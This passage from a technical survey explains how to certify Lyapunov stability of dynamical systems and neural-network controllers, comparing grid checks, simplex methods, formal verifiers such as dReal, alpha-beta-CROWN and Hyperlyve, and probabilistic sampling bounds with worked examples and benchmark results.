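The method is designed for discrete time. It starts from a simple function V, such as a quadratic, and requires V to be lower after M steps than it was at the start. V may rise in between. If g(x) is the state after one step, the sum

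W(x) = V(x) + V(g(x)) + … + V(g^(M−1)(x))

is then an ordinary Lyapunov function, because all the terms except the first and last cancel in W(g(x)) − W(x), and what remains is the change in V over M steps. If the samples don't support the condition for one value of M, the program tries a larger one. For a continuous-time system, Bobiti and Lazar first find W for a discretised version, then test Ẇ < 0 for the original.

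They use the same bounds to choose a sublevel set that trajectories cannot leave. In each undecided box, and in each box along the outer edge of the region, W is at least W(s) − aδ − b. The smallest of these lower bounds is a safe level for the region of attraction. In one two-variable example, the undecided boxes gave a limit of 9.29 and the outer edge gave 11.46, so the certified set is W ≤ 9.29. This took 2,012 samples, while their earlier method, which used overlapping cubes, took 3,191. When they simulated the system from the undecided points, most trajectories went to other equilibria, so most of those points were correctly left out.

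Two steps in the paper are weaker than the main argument. To confirm that V_L decreases near the origin, Bobiti and Lazar use fmincon, a numerical optimiser in Matlab. It searches for a local maximum, so failing to find a violation does not prove there is none. In the two-variable example, a short estimate closes this gap. The next state is

(x₁/2 + x₁² − x₂², −x₂/2 + x₁²),

and its length is at most |x|/2 + √2|x|². That is less than |x| for every nonzero state with |x| below 0.35, and the neighbourhood they use extends only to 0.14. Their last example, a three-variable engine control system, relies on the optimiser more heavily. It failed to confirm a local Lyapunov function there, so they used it to check the undecided boxes directly, and the result is not a full proof.

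The other weak step is the treatment of systems that switch between formulas. The paper adds a term for the jump in F at a switching boundary but measures the jump only at the centre of the box, and it suggests moving the centre off the boundary to make the term zero. This is unsafe if the box still straddles the boundary. Suppose F is −1 for negative x and +1 otherwise, and a box of half-width 1 is centred at −0.1. The slope, the remainder and the jump at the centre are all zero, so the box passes, although F is +1 on almost half of it. The paper's switched example avoids this problem because the first split cuts the box along the boundary.

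The number of samples still grows exponentially with the dimension. The tests don't depend on each other, so many processors can share the work. Bobiti and Lazar point out that with unlimited processors, the running time would depend only on the number of rounds of splitting, but the total computation would be unchanged.

### Triangles instead of balls

When a state lies inside a triangle with a sample at each corner, using all three samples can give a tighter bound than using only the nearest one. The continuous piecewise affine method, which Giesl and Hafstein have surveyed, uses this fact. It divides the region into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions. V is linear on each simplex, so its gradient there is constant and its values at the corners determine it.

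The error between the corners comes only from the curvature of f. Write a state x in the simplex as a weighted average of the corners xᵢ, with weights wᵢ. Let B bound the second derivative of f in every direction, and let h be the diameter of the simplex. When f(xᵢ) is expanded around x and averaged, the first-order terms cancel, which leaves

|f(x) − Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ)| ≤ Bh²/2.

V̇ is therefore negative on the whole simplex if ∇V·f(xᵢ) is below −|∇V|Bh²/2 at each corner. Halving h divides the required margin by four, whereas halving the spacing of an ordinary grid divides it only by two. With a suitable choice of norm, these conditions are linear constraints on the values of V at the corners, so a linear program can find a V that meets them and needs no separate proof. B has to come from a formula for f, and f must be smooth enough for a finite B to exist. In the spiral example, B is zero outside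 the disc, but λ has kinks at the disc's edge and centre, so no finite B exists for a simplex that crosses the edge or contains the centre.

Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, also use simplices, but for systems with no known formula. Their program can ask for f at any state, as one might with a simulator, and it knows a Lipschitz constant L for f. V is a quadratic function with a known gradient, so only f needs to be bounded. If the program has sampled the value y = f(s) at a state s, then

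V̇(x) ≤ ∇V(x)·y + |∇V(x)|·L·|x − s|.

This uses the exact gradient at x instead of the worst gradient in the region. For an evenly spaced grid of radius δ, they require ∇V(x)·y to be below −2MLδ at every state x within δ of the sample, where M bounds the gradient's length. Half that margin, MLδ, would be enough for a proof.

Their main contribution is a condition for unevenly spaced samples. The program connects the samples into simplices. At every state in a simplex, the bound on V̇ from at least one corner must be negative, though different states may rely on different corners. The constraint solver dReal then searches the simplex for a state where all the bounds are zero or positive. If it finds one, the program samples f there. If V̇ is zero or positive at that state, the candidate is wrong, and the learner proposes another. Otherwise, the new sample becomes a corner of smaller simplices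 and the search continues. The solver checks the infinitely many states in each simplex, so the samples are needed only to constrain f.

Varying the spacing between samples can greatly reduce the number needed. For the Van der Pol oscillator, 488 samples and 954 triangles were enough, and the program finished in under two seconds. An earlier method by Zhou and colleagues used an even grid of nine million samples for the same oscillator. Hsieh and colleagues call the comparison rough, partly because the earlier method also designs controllers. The triangles varied in diameter from 0.02 to 0.58, so most of the region needed much sparser sampling than its most difficult part.

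Other systems were much harder. The program certified a steering controller with 829 samples and a path-following vehicle with 9,825. For an inverted pendulum with a neural network controller, it stopped without an answer after 78,182 samples. That controller reacts so abruptly that L is around 10⁴, compared with roughly 10 to 100 for the other systems. The triangles would therefore have had to be smaller than the limit of about 0.00009. A separate check using the pendulum's equations showed that the candidate was in fact a Lyapunov function.

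Hsieh and colleagues also varied the size of the region for eight polynomial systems with two or three variables. They certified seven of the eight at radius 1 and at radius 5, but only four at radius 10. One two-variable system needed 96 samples at radius 1 and 116,843 at radius 5, and exceeded the limit of 500,000 at radius 10. A three-variable system exceeded the limit even at radius 1. The undecided candidates were also true Lyapunov functions, so they went uncertified because the proofs needed more samples than the limit allowed.

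All these regions exclude a ball of radius 0.1 around the equilibrium, and without a formula for f there is no exact linearisation to cover it. The Lipschitz constants must also be supplied. Hsieh and colleagues suggest learning them from data, citing work that shows how many samples this takes. The certificate would then hold only under the learning method's assumptions. If L were the steepest change seen so far, it could fail as the estimate of α did on the spiral grid.

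### Certificates for neural networks

Two papers brought the grid inequality into the study of learned controllers. Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause used it in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) for discrete-time systems whose dynamics are partly unknown. They learn a statistical model of the dynamics and require V to fall enough at each grid point to cover both the gap to the next point and the model's uncertainty. Because the model is statistical, the guarantee holds with a stated probability, even though the argument between grid points is deterministic. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018), Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause made V itself a neural network, with a structure that keeps it positive away from the origin.

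With a network, M₁ and M₂ depend on the weights. The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the norms of its weight matrices. This bound is valid if the activation function has a slope of at most 1, as tanh does, but it is often far too large because it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction by its maximum amount. In *Data-Driven Stability and Optimality Certificates for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, Montenegro, Leudo and Sanfelice instead solve a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with matrix constraints, that accounts for how the layers fit together. Their systems can jump as well as move continuously, so they apply the sample inequality to V̇ during continuous motion and to the change in V at each jump.

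The tighter bound applies to the network, but α also depends on how fast the network's gradient changes, which the paper's proof still bounds with a product of weight norms over the layers. The required margin can therefore be much larger than it would be with the true α. The method also needs activation functions with continuous slopes, such as tanh. The common ReLU function, which is zero for negative inputs and then rises in a straight line, has a kink, so ∇V can jump and V̇ may have no Lipschitz constant.

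Montenegro and colleagues enforce the margin during training. They require V̇ to be at most −τ at every sample and limit the network's Lipschitz constant so that α times the covering radius stays below τ. These requirements work against each other, because V must be steep enough to fall quickly but smooth enough for its samples to represent the states around them. If the samples are too far apart or the system's own Lipschitz constant is large, there may be no network of the chosen size that satisfies both. Montenegro and colleagues leave the question of when a solution exists to future work.

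They also exclude a ball around the target, with a radius larger than the covering radius, for the same reason that uniform grids fail at the equilibrium. They don't use a linearised argument to cover the inside of the ball, so their theorem proves only practical stability, which means that trajectories starting in a certain set around the target reach a smaller neighbourhood of it and stay there, but may not converge to the target.

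## What do full verifiers do that a grid check does not?

A grid check computes V̇ at individual points, while a verifier computes an upper bound on V̇ over each cell. If the bound is negative, the decrease condition holds throughout the cell. Otherwise, either the cell contains a violation or the bound is too loose, so the verifier splits the cell and bounds each part separately. It stops when every cell has passed or when it evaluates V̇ at some state and finds a violation. The Lipschitz grid proof is a simple verifier of this kind, and the others differ from it mainly in how they compute the bound.

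### One cell by interval arithmetic

Take the cell of the spiral example where x₁ runs from 0.1 to 0.4 and x₂ from 0.7 to 0.9. It lies inside the ring and far from the disc, so λ is 1 and V̇ = 2x₁ẋ₁ + 2x₂ẋ₂. Interval arithmetic replaces each variable with its range:

- ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 2x₂ lies between −0.4 + 1.4 = 1.0 and −0.1 + 1.8 = 1.7, so 2x₁ẋ₁ lies between 0.2 and 1.36.
- ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.8 − 0.9 = −1.7 and −0.2 − 0.7 = −0.9, so 2x₂ẋ₂ lies between −3.06 and −1.26.
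- V̇ therefore lies between −2.86 and 0.10.

The upper bound is positive, so the cell does not pass, although the true maximum of V̇ on it is −1.0. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. The first term is largest when x₂ is 0.9, and the second when x₂ is 0.7, but no state has both values. Splitting the cell at x₁ = 0.25 lowers the upper bounds to −0.41 and −0.44, so both halves pass.

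The bounds also depend on how the formula is written. Because each variable appears only once in V̇ = −2x₁² − 2x₂², interval arithmetic gives the exact range, −1.94 to −1.0, without a split. A trained network rarely simplifies like this, so a verifier needs better bounds or many more splits.

The same procedure finds the flaw that the 100 × 100 grid of cell centres missed. With V̇ written as −2λV, all but four of the roughly 4,000 cells in the ring pass immediately. Those four meet at (0.8, 0), where λ can be as low as −0.01 and the upper bound on V̇ is 0.0128. The verifier cuts each of them into quarters. Three of the quarters pass, and the verifier cuts the fourth, which touches (0.8, 0), in the same way. By the eighth round this quarter is about 0.00008 wide and V̇ is positive at its centre, which proves that the candidate fails. The search checks 128 cells on top of the original grid,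 whereas a uniform grid would need about 200 million points to be sure of hitting the growth set.

### Searching for a violation with a tolerance

A satisfiability solver searches the region, except for a small ball around the origin, for a state where V̇ ≥ 0. dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke introduced in 2013, can do this for formulas that contain products, sines and exponentials. It uses interval arithmetic to discard parts of the region where V̇ ≥ 0 cannot hold, then splits what remains. If nothing remains, it returns "unsat", which proves the decrease condition.

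Otherwise dReal returns a small box and the answer "δ-sat", where δ is a tolerance that the user sets. This means the formula can hold when relaxed by δ, so the box may contain only states where V̇ is negative but above −δ. The tolerance can therefore cause false alarms, but it doesn't weaken a proof.

False alarms are hard to avoid near the equilibrium. In the spiral example, V̇ is −2|x|² there, so it is above −0.001 everywhere within 0.022 of the origin. With δ = 0.001, dReal could report a violation at any of these states. To prevent this, the user has to lower δ or exclude a larger ball around the origin. FOSSIL and LyZNet, two tools that use dReal, exclude balls with radii of about 0.0001 and 0.01 respectively, according to the second of two 2026 papers on *Hyperlyve*.

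In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang and colleagues established the pattern of training a network on samples and then passing it to a solver. They used dReal as the solver, but applied the method to small networks.

### Neurons as switches

Mixed-integer programming suits networks and dynamics made of linear pieces. A ReLU neuron with input z has the output y = max(0, z). If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly, with the help of a variable b that can only be 0 or 1:

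y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

The inequalities force y to be 0 when b is 0 and to equal z when b is 1. The solver maximises the change in V subject to these constraints.

To get an upper bound on that maximum, the solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The bound is loose because the relaxed neuron can produce outputs that the real one cannot. With z between −1 and 1, it can output 0.5 when z is 0, although the true output is 0. To remove this looseness, the solver splits the problem into one case with b = 0 and another with b = 1, and repeats this for one neuron after another. Forty neurons have about a trillion on–off patterns, but a good bound rules out many of them at once.

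The method is most natural in discrete time, because the one-step change V(g(x)) − V(x) is piecewise linear whenever V and g are. If the system is smooth, the user must first approximate it with a piecewise linear one, and the proof applies to the original system only if it accounts for the approximation error.

### Passing bounds through the network

α,β-CROWN uses a similar relaxation but doesn't have to solve a linear program for every cell. It replaces each neuron with two straight lines, one above its curve and one below. For a ReLU neuron with z between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2 and the lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines layer by layer turns the whole expression for V̇ into a single linear function of the state that is never below V̇ in the cell. The maximum of a linear function on a box is at a corner, so the program can compute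 it directly.

The program then adjusts the slopes α by gradient steps to tighten the bound. When it splits on whether a neuron is on or off, it adds this constraint to the bound through more adjustable numbers, the β in its name. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a description of the method by its developers. The program runs on graphics processors and can also bound tanh, sines and other smooth functions, so the user doesn't have to approximate the dynamics with linear pieces. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses it to verify learned controllers together with their Lyapunov functions.

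### One linear region at a time

Hyperlyve first divides the state space into all the regions where the same ReLU neurons are active, then checks each region separately. The network is linear on each region, so the gradient of V is constant there. To prove that V is positive on a region, Hyperlyve only needs to evaluate V at the corners, since a linear function has its minimum at one of them. For the decrease condition, it has to bound ∇V · f, but only f varies within the region. When α,β-CROWN works on the whole domain, it has to bound the gradient and the dynamics together, and the looseness in one bound compounds the looseness in the other.

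The verifier finds the regions by starting in one and crossing each of its sides. Each crossing switches at least one neuron on or off, and the verifier solves a small linear program to confirm that a region exists on the other side. In a deeper network, the second layer divides each first-layer region independently of its neighbours, so many processors can work at once.

The number of regions depends on the number of neurons and state variables. Ten neurons in one hidden layer divide a plane into at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, and two test networks of this size in the first *Hyperlyve* paper had 54 and 55. With 80 neurons and four state variables, the maximum is about 1.7 million, and the two test networks of that size had 877,000 and 1.02 million.

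Jumps in the gradient at the borders between regions rule out the grid proof, but a full verifier can handle them. A trajectory that starts on a border initially moves through one of the adjoining regions or along its edge, so V changes at that region's rate. If the upper bound on ∇V · f is negative in every region, including its edges, V also decreases at the borders.

The two papers differ in how they check ∇V · f. The first uses the optimiser SHGO, which samples a region and then searches uphill from the most promising samples. SHGO is guaranteed to find the true maximum only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The paper calls its method sound, but a "verified" result rests on a sampled check inside each region. Any counterexample it finds is still conclusive.

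The second paper replaces SHGO with branch and bound. It encloses the region in a box and computes a linear upper bound there. If that bound is too loose, a linear program finds its maximum within the region itself, and the method splits the box if necessary. If the bound is negative on every box, the candidate is proved valid everywhere in the region except a small hole around the origin. The method is also complete, meaning that it eventually verifies every valid candidate, but only if the number of splits is unlimited.

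### Bounds that use the slope and curvature

A network can also be designed to be easier to bound. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build V and the controller from layers whose Lipschitz constant is fixed in advance. Limiting V's Lipschitz constant need not exclude good candidates, because rescaling V doesn't affect the proof. The fixed constant also gives explicit bounds on the network's second and third derivatives.

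Their verifier uses these limits to bound a function F over a box from its value at the centre s. If v is the vector of half-widths of the box and H bounds the curvature of F, then

F(x) ≤ F(s) + |∇F(s)|·v + H|v|²/2,

where |∇F(s)| contains the absolute value of each slope. The verifier also computes a bound from the Lipschitz constant alone and one that uses the third derivatives, and keeps the tightest.

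The cell from the interval calculation has its centre at (0.25, 0.8), where V̇ is −1.405, and H is 4 on the cell. The formula gives an upper bound of −0.87, so the cell passes without being split. A Lipschitz constant of 4 gives a bound of −0.68. The general product formula for α gives a constant of about 8.9 even without the disc, and the resulting bound of +0.21 is looser than the one from interval arithmetic.

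The slope formula's advantage grows as cells shrink, because its uncertainty falls with the square of the cell's width, as in the piecewise affine method. In four dimensions, 100 times more precision multiplies the worst-case number of cells by 100 million with a Lipschitz bound and by 10,000 with the slope formula.

Wei and colleagues also use a tolerance δ, but in the opposite direction to dReal's. Their program returns "success" once it has computed the worst value of the condition to within δ, even if a violation smaller than δ remains possible. For example, if the condition is V̇ ≤ −ω(x), with ω positive away from the origin, success proves only that V̇ ≤ −ω(x) + δ, which still means V decreases wherever ω exceeds δ.

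### Returning counterexamples to training

When a verifier refutes a candidate, it also supplies a state where the candidate fails. Adding that state to the training set gives counterexample-guided synthesis, a loop that alternates between training and verification. The second *Hyperlyve* paper runs it as follows:

1. The learner trains V on states spread evenly over the region.
2. The verifier checks every linear region and returns a counterexample from each one that fails.
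3. A local search moves each counterexample to the decrease condition to a nearby state where the violation is worst.
4. The learner adds these states to those from earlier rounds, draws a fresh sample of the region, and trains again.

The loop ends when the verifier finds no violation. Training on samples does not weaken the result, because the verifier checks the final candidate over the whole region. But the loop may never end, since the learner can create a new violation while removing another.

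The paper also smooths the training loss. The usual penalty is zero at states where V̇ is zero, while the smoothed penalty is about 0.09 there. A small penalty remains where V̇ is slightly negative, so training continues to push V̇ down.

The number of counterexamples a verifier returns per round also affects learning. On an early candidate for the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Hyperlyve each found a first violation in about two seconds. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck then stopped, while Hyperlyve continued for another nine seconds and found violations in 221 regions, which gave the learner much more to correct. False alarms from a solver such as dReal can harm learning, because they make the learner change V where nothing was wrong.

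### How far verification reaches

The second *Hyperlyve* paper compares four complete pipelines with a limit of one hour per run. FOSSIL and LyZNet use dReal. The third is the two-stage method of Li, Zhong, Hu and Zhang (2025), which trains V to approximate the solution of Zubov's equation. That solution is 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, so the first stage estimates how far the region extends. The second stage certifies the result with α,β-CROWN. The times below include training and are averaged over successful runs.

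| System | State variables | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Two-stage Zubov method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, x₁ up to 10 | 2 | 12 s | 225 s | 410 s | 8 s |
| Same system, x₁ up to 100 | 2 | timeout | 175 s | timeout | 19 s |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
| Lorenz system, stable setting | 3 | timeout | 251 s | 425 s | 43 s |
| Two-link robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | no usable certificate | 3,194 s |
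| Epidemic model | 5 | 112 s | not run | not run | 10 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 s |

These networks are small. Hyperlyve's certificate for the robot arm has three layers of 14 neurons and about 3,000 linear regions, and its certificate for the Lorenz system has two layers of 24 neurons and about 11,000 regions. The two-stage method used two layers of 40 or 64 neurons. On the robot arm, it either certified an extremely small region or produced no certificate.

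The comparison comes from Hyperlyve's own developers, and the tools don't all prove the same thing. LyZNet and the two-stage method certify a region of attraction, while Hyperlyve and FOSSIL check the decrease condition on a given box. Some of the competing tools can also design the controller, but Hyperlyve needs one that is already trained.

Enumeration is fast when a simple network is enough, so the ten-variable result doesn't mean that high dimensions are easy in general. The epidemic certificate has only 107 linear regions in ten dimensions, while a grid with just three points per axis would have 59,049 points. The robot arm has only four variables but took more than 40 times as long, nearly the full hour.

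Verifying a finished candidate takes less time than running the whole loop. The second paper tested Hyperlyve on the same candidates as α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which placed first and second in VNN-COMP 2026. Hyperlyve verified the robot arm's certificate in 143 seconds, while neither of the others finished within an hour. On the epidemic model with seven to ten variables, Hyperlyve took about three seconds and the others again ran out of time. Vibecheck was faster on the Lorenz system, taking 8.4 seconds to Hyperlyve's 11.7.

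The competition includes a Lyapunov benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and a 275-parameter network. Ladner and colleagues report that each of its 80 tasks covers a random region where V lies between two values, with an average time limit under half a minute. The tasks are this small partly because the benchmark replaces the drone's equations with a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate them. Solving a task therefore gives a proof about the approximation, not about the original equations.

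Verification quickly gets harder as the number of variables grows, as the examples with six variables in a competition and ten in a favourable case show. The second *Hyperlyve* paper argues that checking the decrease condition for a ReLU candidate is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but every known method for proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

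### Candidates that survived a search and then failed

A late candidate for the robot arm gives the clearest example of what a verifier adds. In the tests, α,β-CROWN ran a gradient-based search for violations before computing bounds. On an early candidate, it found a violation in 2.6 seconds. The late candidate was closer to a valid function, and α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds to refute it, which suggests that the initial search found nothing. Vibecheck found no violation within the hour. Hyperlyve found one in 13 seconds, then checked the remaining regions and established that no others failed. A late candidate for the Lorenz system also failed in a single region, which α,β-CROWN found in 47 seconds and Hyperlyve in about three.

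The first *Hyperlyve* paper reports a similar case with a 50-neuron candidate in four dimensions. α,β-CROWN proved that V was positive everywhere and that it decreased in seven of eight parts of the region. It spent the rest of its two hours on the last part, where it examined 136 million subproblems without reaching an answer. Hyperlyve took 390 seconds to find three counterexamples among 14,474 linear regions.

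Neither paper reports whether these candidates had zero loss on their training samples, so the papers don't show how often violations exist when a grid check finds none. Some of the violations may have been large enough for a grid to catch. If the three counterexamples came from regions of average size and V̇ was positive throughout those regions, 10,000 random states would have had only about a 13% chance of missing all three. But violations usually fill only part of a region, and regions vary greatly in size, so the true probability could be much higher.

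SoundnessBench, another VNN-COMP benchmark, includes properties with deliberately planted counterexamples that gradient-based searches have difficulty finding, in order to catch verifiers that claim to have proved a false property. SobolBox, an entrant in the competition, samples a network, searches for its extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if those outputs satisfy it. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", and the same description fits a grid check that finds no violations.

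### What a proof still assumes

A verifier proves a statement about the formula for f, and the real system may behave differently. Wei and colleagues allow for this by treating the difference between the model and the system as a disturbance of limited size. V must then fall for every disturbance within the limit. In the spiral example without its disc, a disturbance of size at most ε adds at most 2|x|ε to V̇, which gives

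V̇ ≤ −2|x|² + 2|x|ε.

The Lyapunov function's derivative along trajectories is negative only where |x| > ε, so it proves that trajectories approach the disc of radius ε around the origin, but not that they converge to the origin.

Most proofs also treat the computer's arithmetic as exact. Rounding can change the sign of V̇ where it is close to zero, and different software can evaluate the same network slightly differently. Ladner and colleagues had to write scoring rules that account for this. A counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the property with zero tolerance when a reference program evaluates it. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, but the other tool's proof also stands. They acknowledge that even the zero-tolerance test depends on how the reference program rounds. Interval arithmetic can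 avoid the problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes the bounds slightly looser.

Rounding also limits how small the hole around the origin can be. Hyperlyve's hole has a half-width of 10⁻⁶, much smaller than those of the tools it was compared with. A ReLU candidate helps because it grows linearly near the origin, so V̇ approaches zero more slowly than it does for a quadratic V. In the spiral example, at a distance of 10⁻⁶ from the origin, V̇ is −10⁻⁶ for V = |x| but −2 × 10⁻¹² for V = |x|².

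Finally, a proof of convergence from a whole box assumes that trajectories stay in the box. The second *Hyperlyve* paper concludes from its checks that a system is asymptotically stable throughout the box, but one of its own test systems shows the gap in this argument. In the polynomial system,

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂,

and the smaller box runs from −10 to 10 in both directions. At the corner (10, 10), ẋ₁ is 90, so the state leaves the box immediately. Solving the equations shows that x₁ rises to about 8,100 before it falls. The trajectory does eventually converge to the origin, but it spends much of its time in states that the verifier never checked. The epidemic model doesn't have this problem, because its variables are infected fractions and the equations keep them between 0 and 1.

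## What can random samples guarantee?

Random sampling still takes little computation when full verification takes too much, but its guarantee is weaker. It only gives an upper bound on how much of the region can violate the decrease condition.

Suppose a tester draws N states independently from some distribution, such as the uniform distribution on the region, and the candidate passes at all of them. Let p be the violating share, meaning the probability that a state drawn from this distribution violates the condition. Each draw misses the violations with probability 1 − p, so all N miss them with probability

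(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−pN).

If p were greater than ln(1/δ)/N, this probability would be below δ. The tester can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/N.

If a candidate passes at all 10,000 samples, the upper bound on its violating share at 95% confidence is 3.0/10,000, or 0.03%. The 95% refers to the random draw of the samples. A candidate with a violating share above 0.03% would pass all 10,000 tests less than 5% of the time. For a fixed bound, the required number of samples grows slowly with confidence, since 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many as 95%. It grows faster as the bound shrinks, since halving the bound takes twice as many samples.

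If k of the N samples fail, they refute the candidate, but the tester can still bound p. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(N−i) = δ, summed from i = 0 to k.

With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, one failure gives a bound of 0.047% and ten failures give 0.17%. Liu and colleagues suggest using the Chernoff bound. Its simplest form, p ≤ k/N + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), is easier to compute but much looser when failures are rare. With no failures among 10,000 samples, it gives 1.2%, about forty times the zero-failure bound above.

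### A volume, not a location

When the samples are uniform, p is a share of the region's volume. The derivation does not depend on the number of state variables, so 10,000 clean samples give a bound of 0.03% in nine dimensions as in two. But a violating region with that share of the volume can be much wider in nine dimensions. A disc with 0.03% of the area of the square from −1 to 1 has a radius of 0.02, while a ball with 0.03% of the volume of the nine-dimensional cube with the same side has a radius of 0.71.

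The bound also does not determine where the violations are or how many pieces they form. On the ring of the spiral example, 0.03% is an area of 0.00048. Violations with that area could form a disc of radius 0.012, which few trajectories would meet, or a band 0.0001 wide all the way around the origin, which every trajectory from the outer edge would have to cross to converge.

The bound applies only to the distribution the tester samples from. If the tester draws states from recorded runs, the bound applies to the states those runs tend to visit. Sampling from a slice of the state space limits only the share of that slice where violations occur.

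In the spiral example, the growth set is so small that a tester needs tens of millions of uniform samples to expect a single hit. The tester needs far fewer samples for the stricter conditions.

| Condition tested | Violating share of the ring | Samples to expect one hit | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V̇ < 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 52 million | 156 million |
| V̇ < −V | 0.005% | 20,000 | 60,000 |
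| V̇ < −1.99V | 0.019% | 5,200 | 15,400 |

If 10,000 random samples all satisfy V̇ < 0, a tester would correctly report that the violating share p is at most 0.03%. This bound is about 15,000 times the true share, but V is still not a Lyapunov function on the ring.

### Why a regular grid does not qualify

The bound requires independent draws, and the points of a regular grid are not independent, because the position of one determines all the others. Suppose the violations repeat with the same spacing as the grid and cover half of every cell. If the grid points fall in the other half, they miss every violation, however many points there are. Even if the whole grid is shifted by a random amount, half of all shifts still miss every violation.

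The bound for clean samples still holds if the tester divides the region into N cells of equal volume and independently draws one random state from each. The probability of missing every violation is then the product of the factors 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the violating share of cell i. This product is at most (1 − p)^N, where p is the average of the pᵢ. On the 100 × 100 grid described earlier, the cell centres never land in the disc, but one random point per cell would find a violation of V̇ < −1.99V about 58% of the time.

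### Fresh samples

The bound also assumes that the tester chooses the candidate before drawing the samples. Training samples break this assumption, because the learner adjusts V until it passes at those points. A flexible enough network could pass at all of them and fail almost everywhere else.

The cost of reusing the training samples is easiest to calculate when the learner chooses from a finite list of M candidates. Any one candidate with violating share p passes with probability at most e^(−pN), so the probability that at least one candidate with a share of p or more passes is at most M·e^(−pN). The bound becomes

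p ≤ (ln M + ln(1/δ))/N.

A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 22,200. With 10,000 samples, the bound on p is 2.2, which is useless because p cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 2.2 million samples. With 10,000 fresh samples, the bound is 0.03% for a network of any size.

A loop that tests a candidate, retrains it on the failures and tests again needs a new random sample each round, because samples are no longer fresh once the learner has trained on them. Each round also gives a bad candidate another chance to pass. To allow for up to 20 rounds, the tester can divide δ by 20, which raises the bound from 0.03% to 0.06%.

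### Bounds for a candidate's own training data

When data are scarce, a generalisation bound can put an upper limit on a candidate's error using its training data. Boffi, Tu and colleagues prove such a bound for systems with unknown equations in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020). They draw n starting states at random and record the trajectory from each. The learned V must satisfy the decrease condition with a margin γ at every point of every recorded trajectory. The error is the probability that a new trajectory violates the condition anywhere.

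For a smooth V with k adjustable parameters, they show that the error is at most a constant times

k·log³n/(γ²n),

plus a term of order 1/n that depends on the confidence level. The error therefore falls roughly in proportion to k/n. The margin is needed because it leaves room for V to behave slightly worse on new trajectories than on the recorded ones. The theorem assumes that all trajectories stay in a bounded set and that the learner succeeds on all the training data. It gives a rate but no usable percentage, because the constant includes a factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

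For their neural candidates, Boffi and colleagues measure the error on fresh trajectories instead. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot recovers from a random push, and a trajectory counts as a failure if V does not fall as required at even one of 199 steps. They trained V on 50,000 trajectories, tested it on 10,000 new ones, and computed an upper bound on the error with 99% confidence. The median bound over 30 repetitions was 1.11%. With no failures it would have been 0.05%, so a bound of 1.11% corresponds to about 80 failures among the 10,000. When they held back a tenth of the 50,000 trajectories for testing instead of collecting new ones, the median bound was 1.99%.

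### The scenario approach

The scenario approach also uses the training data to bound the error. It replaces a condition on infinitely many states or trajectories with the same condition on a random sample, solves that smaller problem, and bounds the probability that the solution violates the condition on a new draw. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares such guarantees to those of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. In its comparison, "probably" refers to the confidence level and "approximately correct" to the permitted probability of violation.

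The classical theory covers only convex problems, and training a neural network is not convex. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore trains the network with any method and then solves a linear program for the final set of weights. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, use compression. Suppose training on five of 1,000 trajectories gives the same network as training on all of them. The other 995 did not influence the result, so they serve much like fresh tests. The bound depends on how many trajectories are needed to reproduce the network, regardless of the number of weights or state variables.

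Rickard and colleagues trained three certificates for a two-variable discrete-time system, each on 1,000 trajectories. With 99.999% confidence, the average bounds on the failure probability were 2.6% for the certificate for reaching a goal, 4.4% for avoiding an unsafe set, and 3.5% for doing both. A safety certificate for an eight-variable system had a bound of 1.9%. But the bound can be very loose. When they enlarged the unsafe set so that about 1.3% of trajectories entered it, the bound was 38.7%.

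These guarantees still depend partly on a grid check. A certificate must also meet conditions that do not involve the system's motion, such as being at most zero on all starting states. Rickard and colleagues check these conditions at a fixed, dense set of points, and the probabilistic bound does not cover the gaps between those points.

They also computed a bound without a certificate, by checking directly whether each sampled trajectory reached the goal or stayed safe. For the two-variable system, this gave a bound of 1.1% in a few seconds, while training the certificates took 2 to 4.5 hours. They argue that a certificate is useful in itself, for instance as a step towards designing controllers. But if the only question is how often the system fails within a fixed time, simulated runs alone give a tighter bound.

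### Conformal prediction

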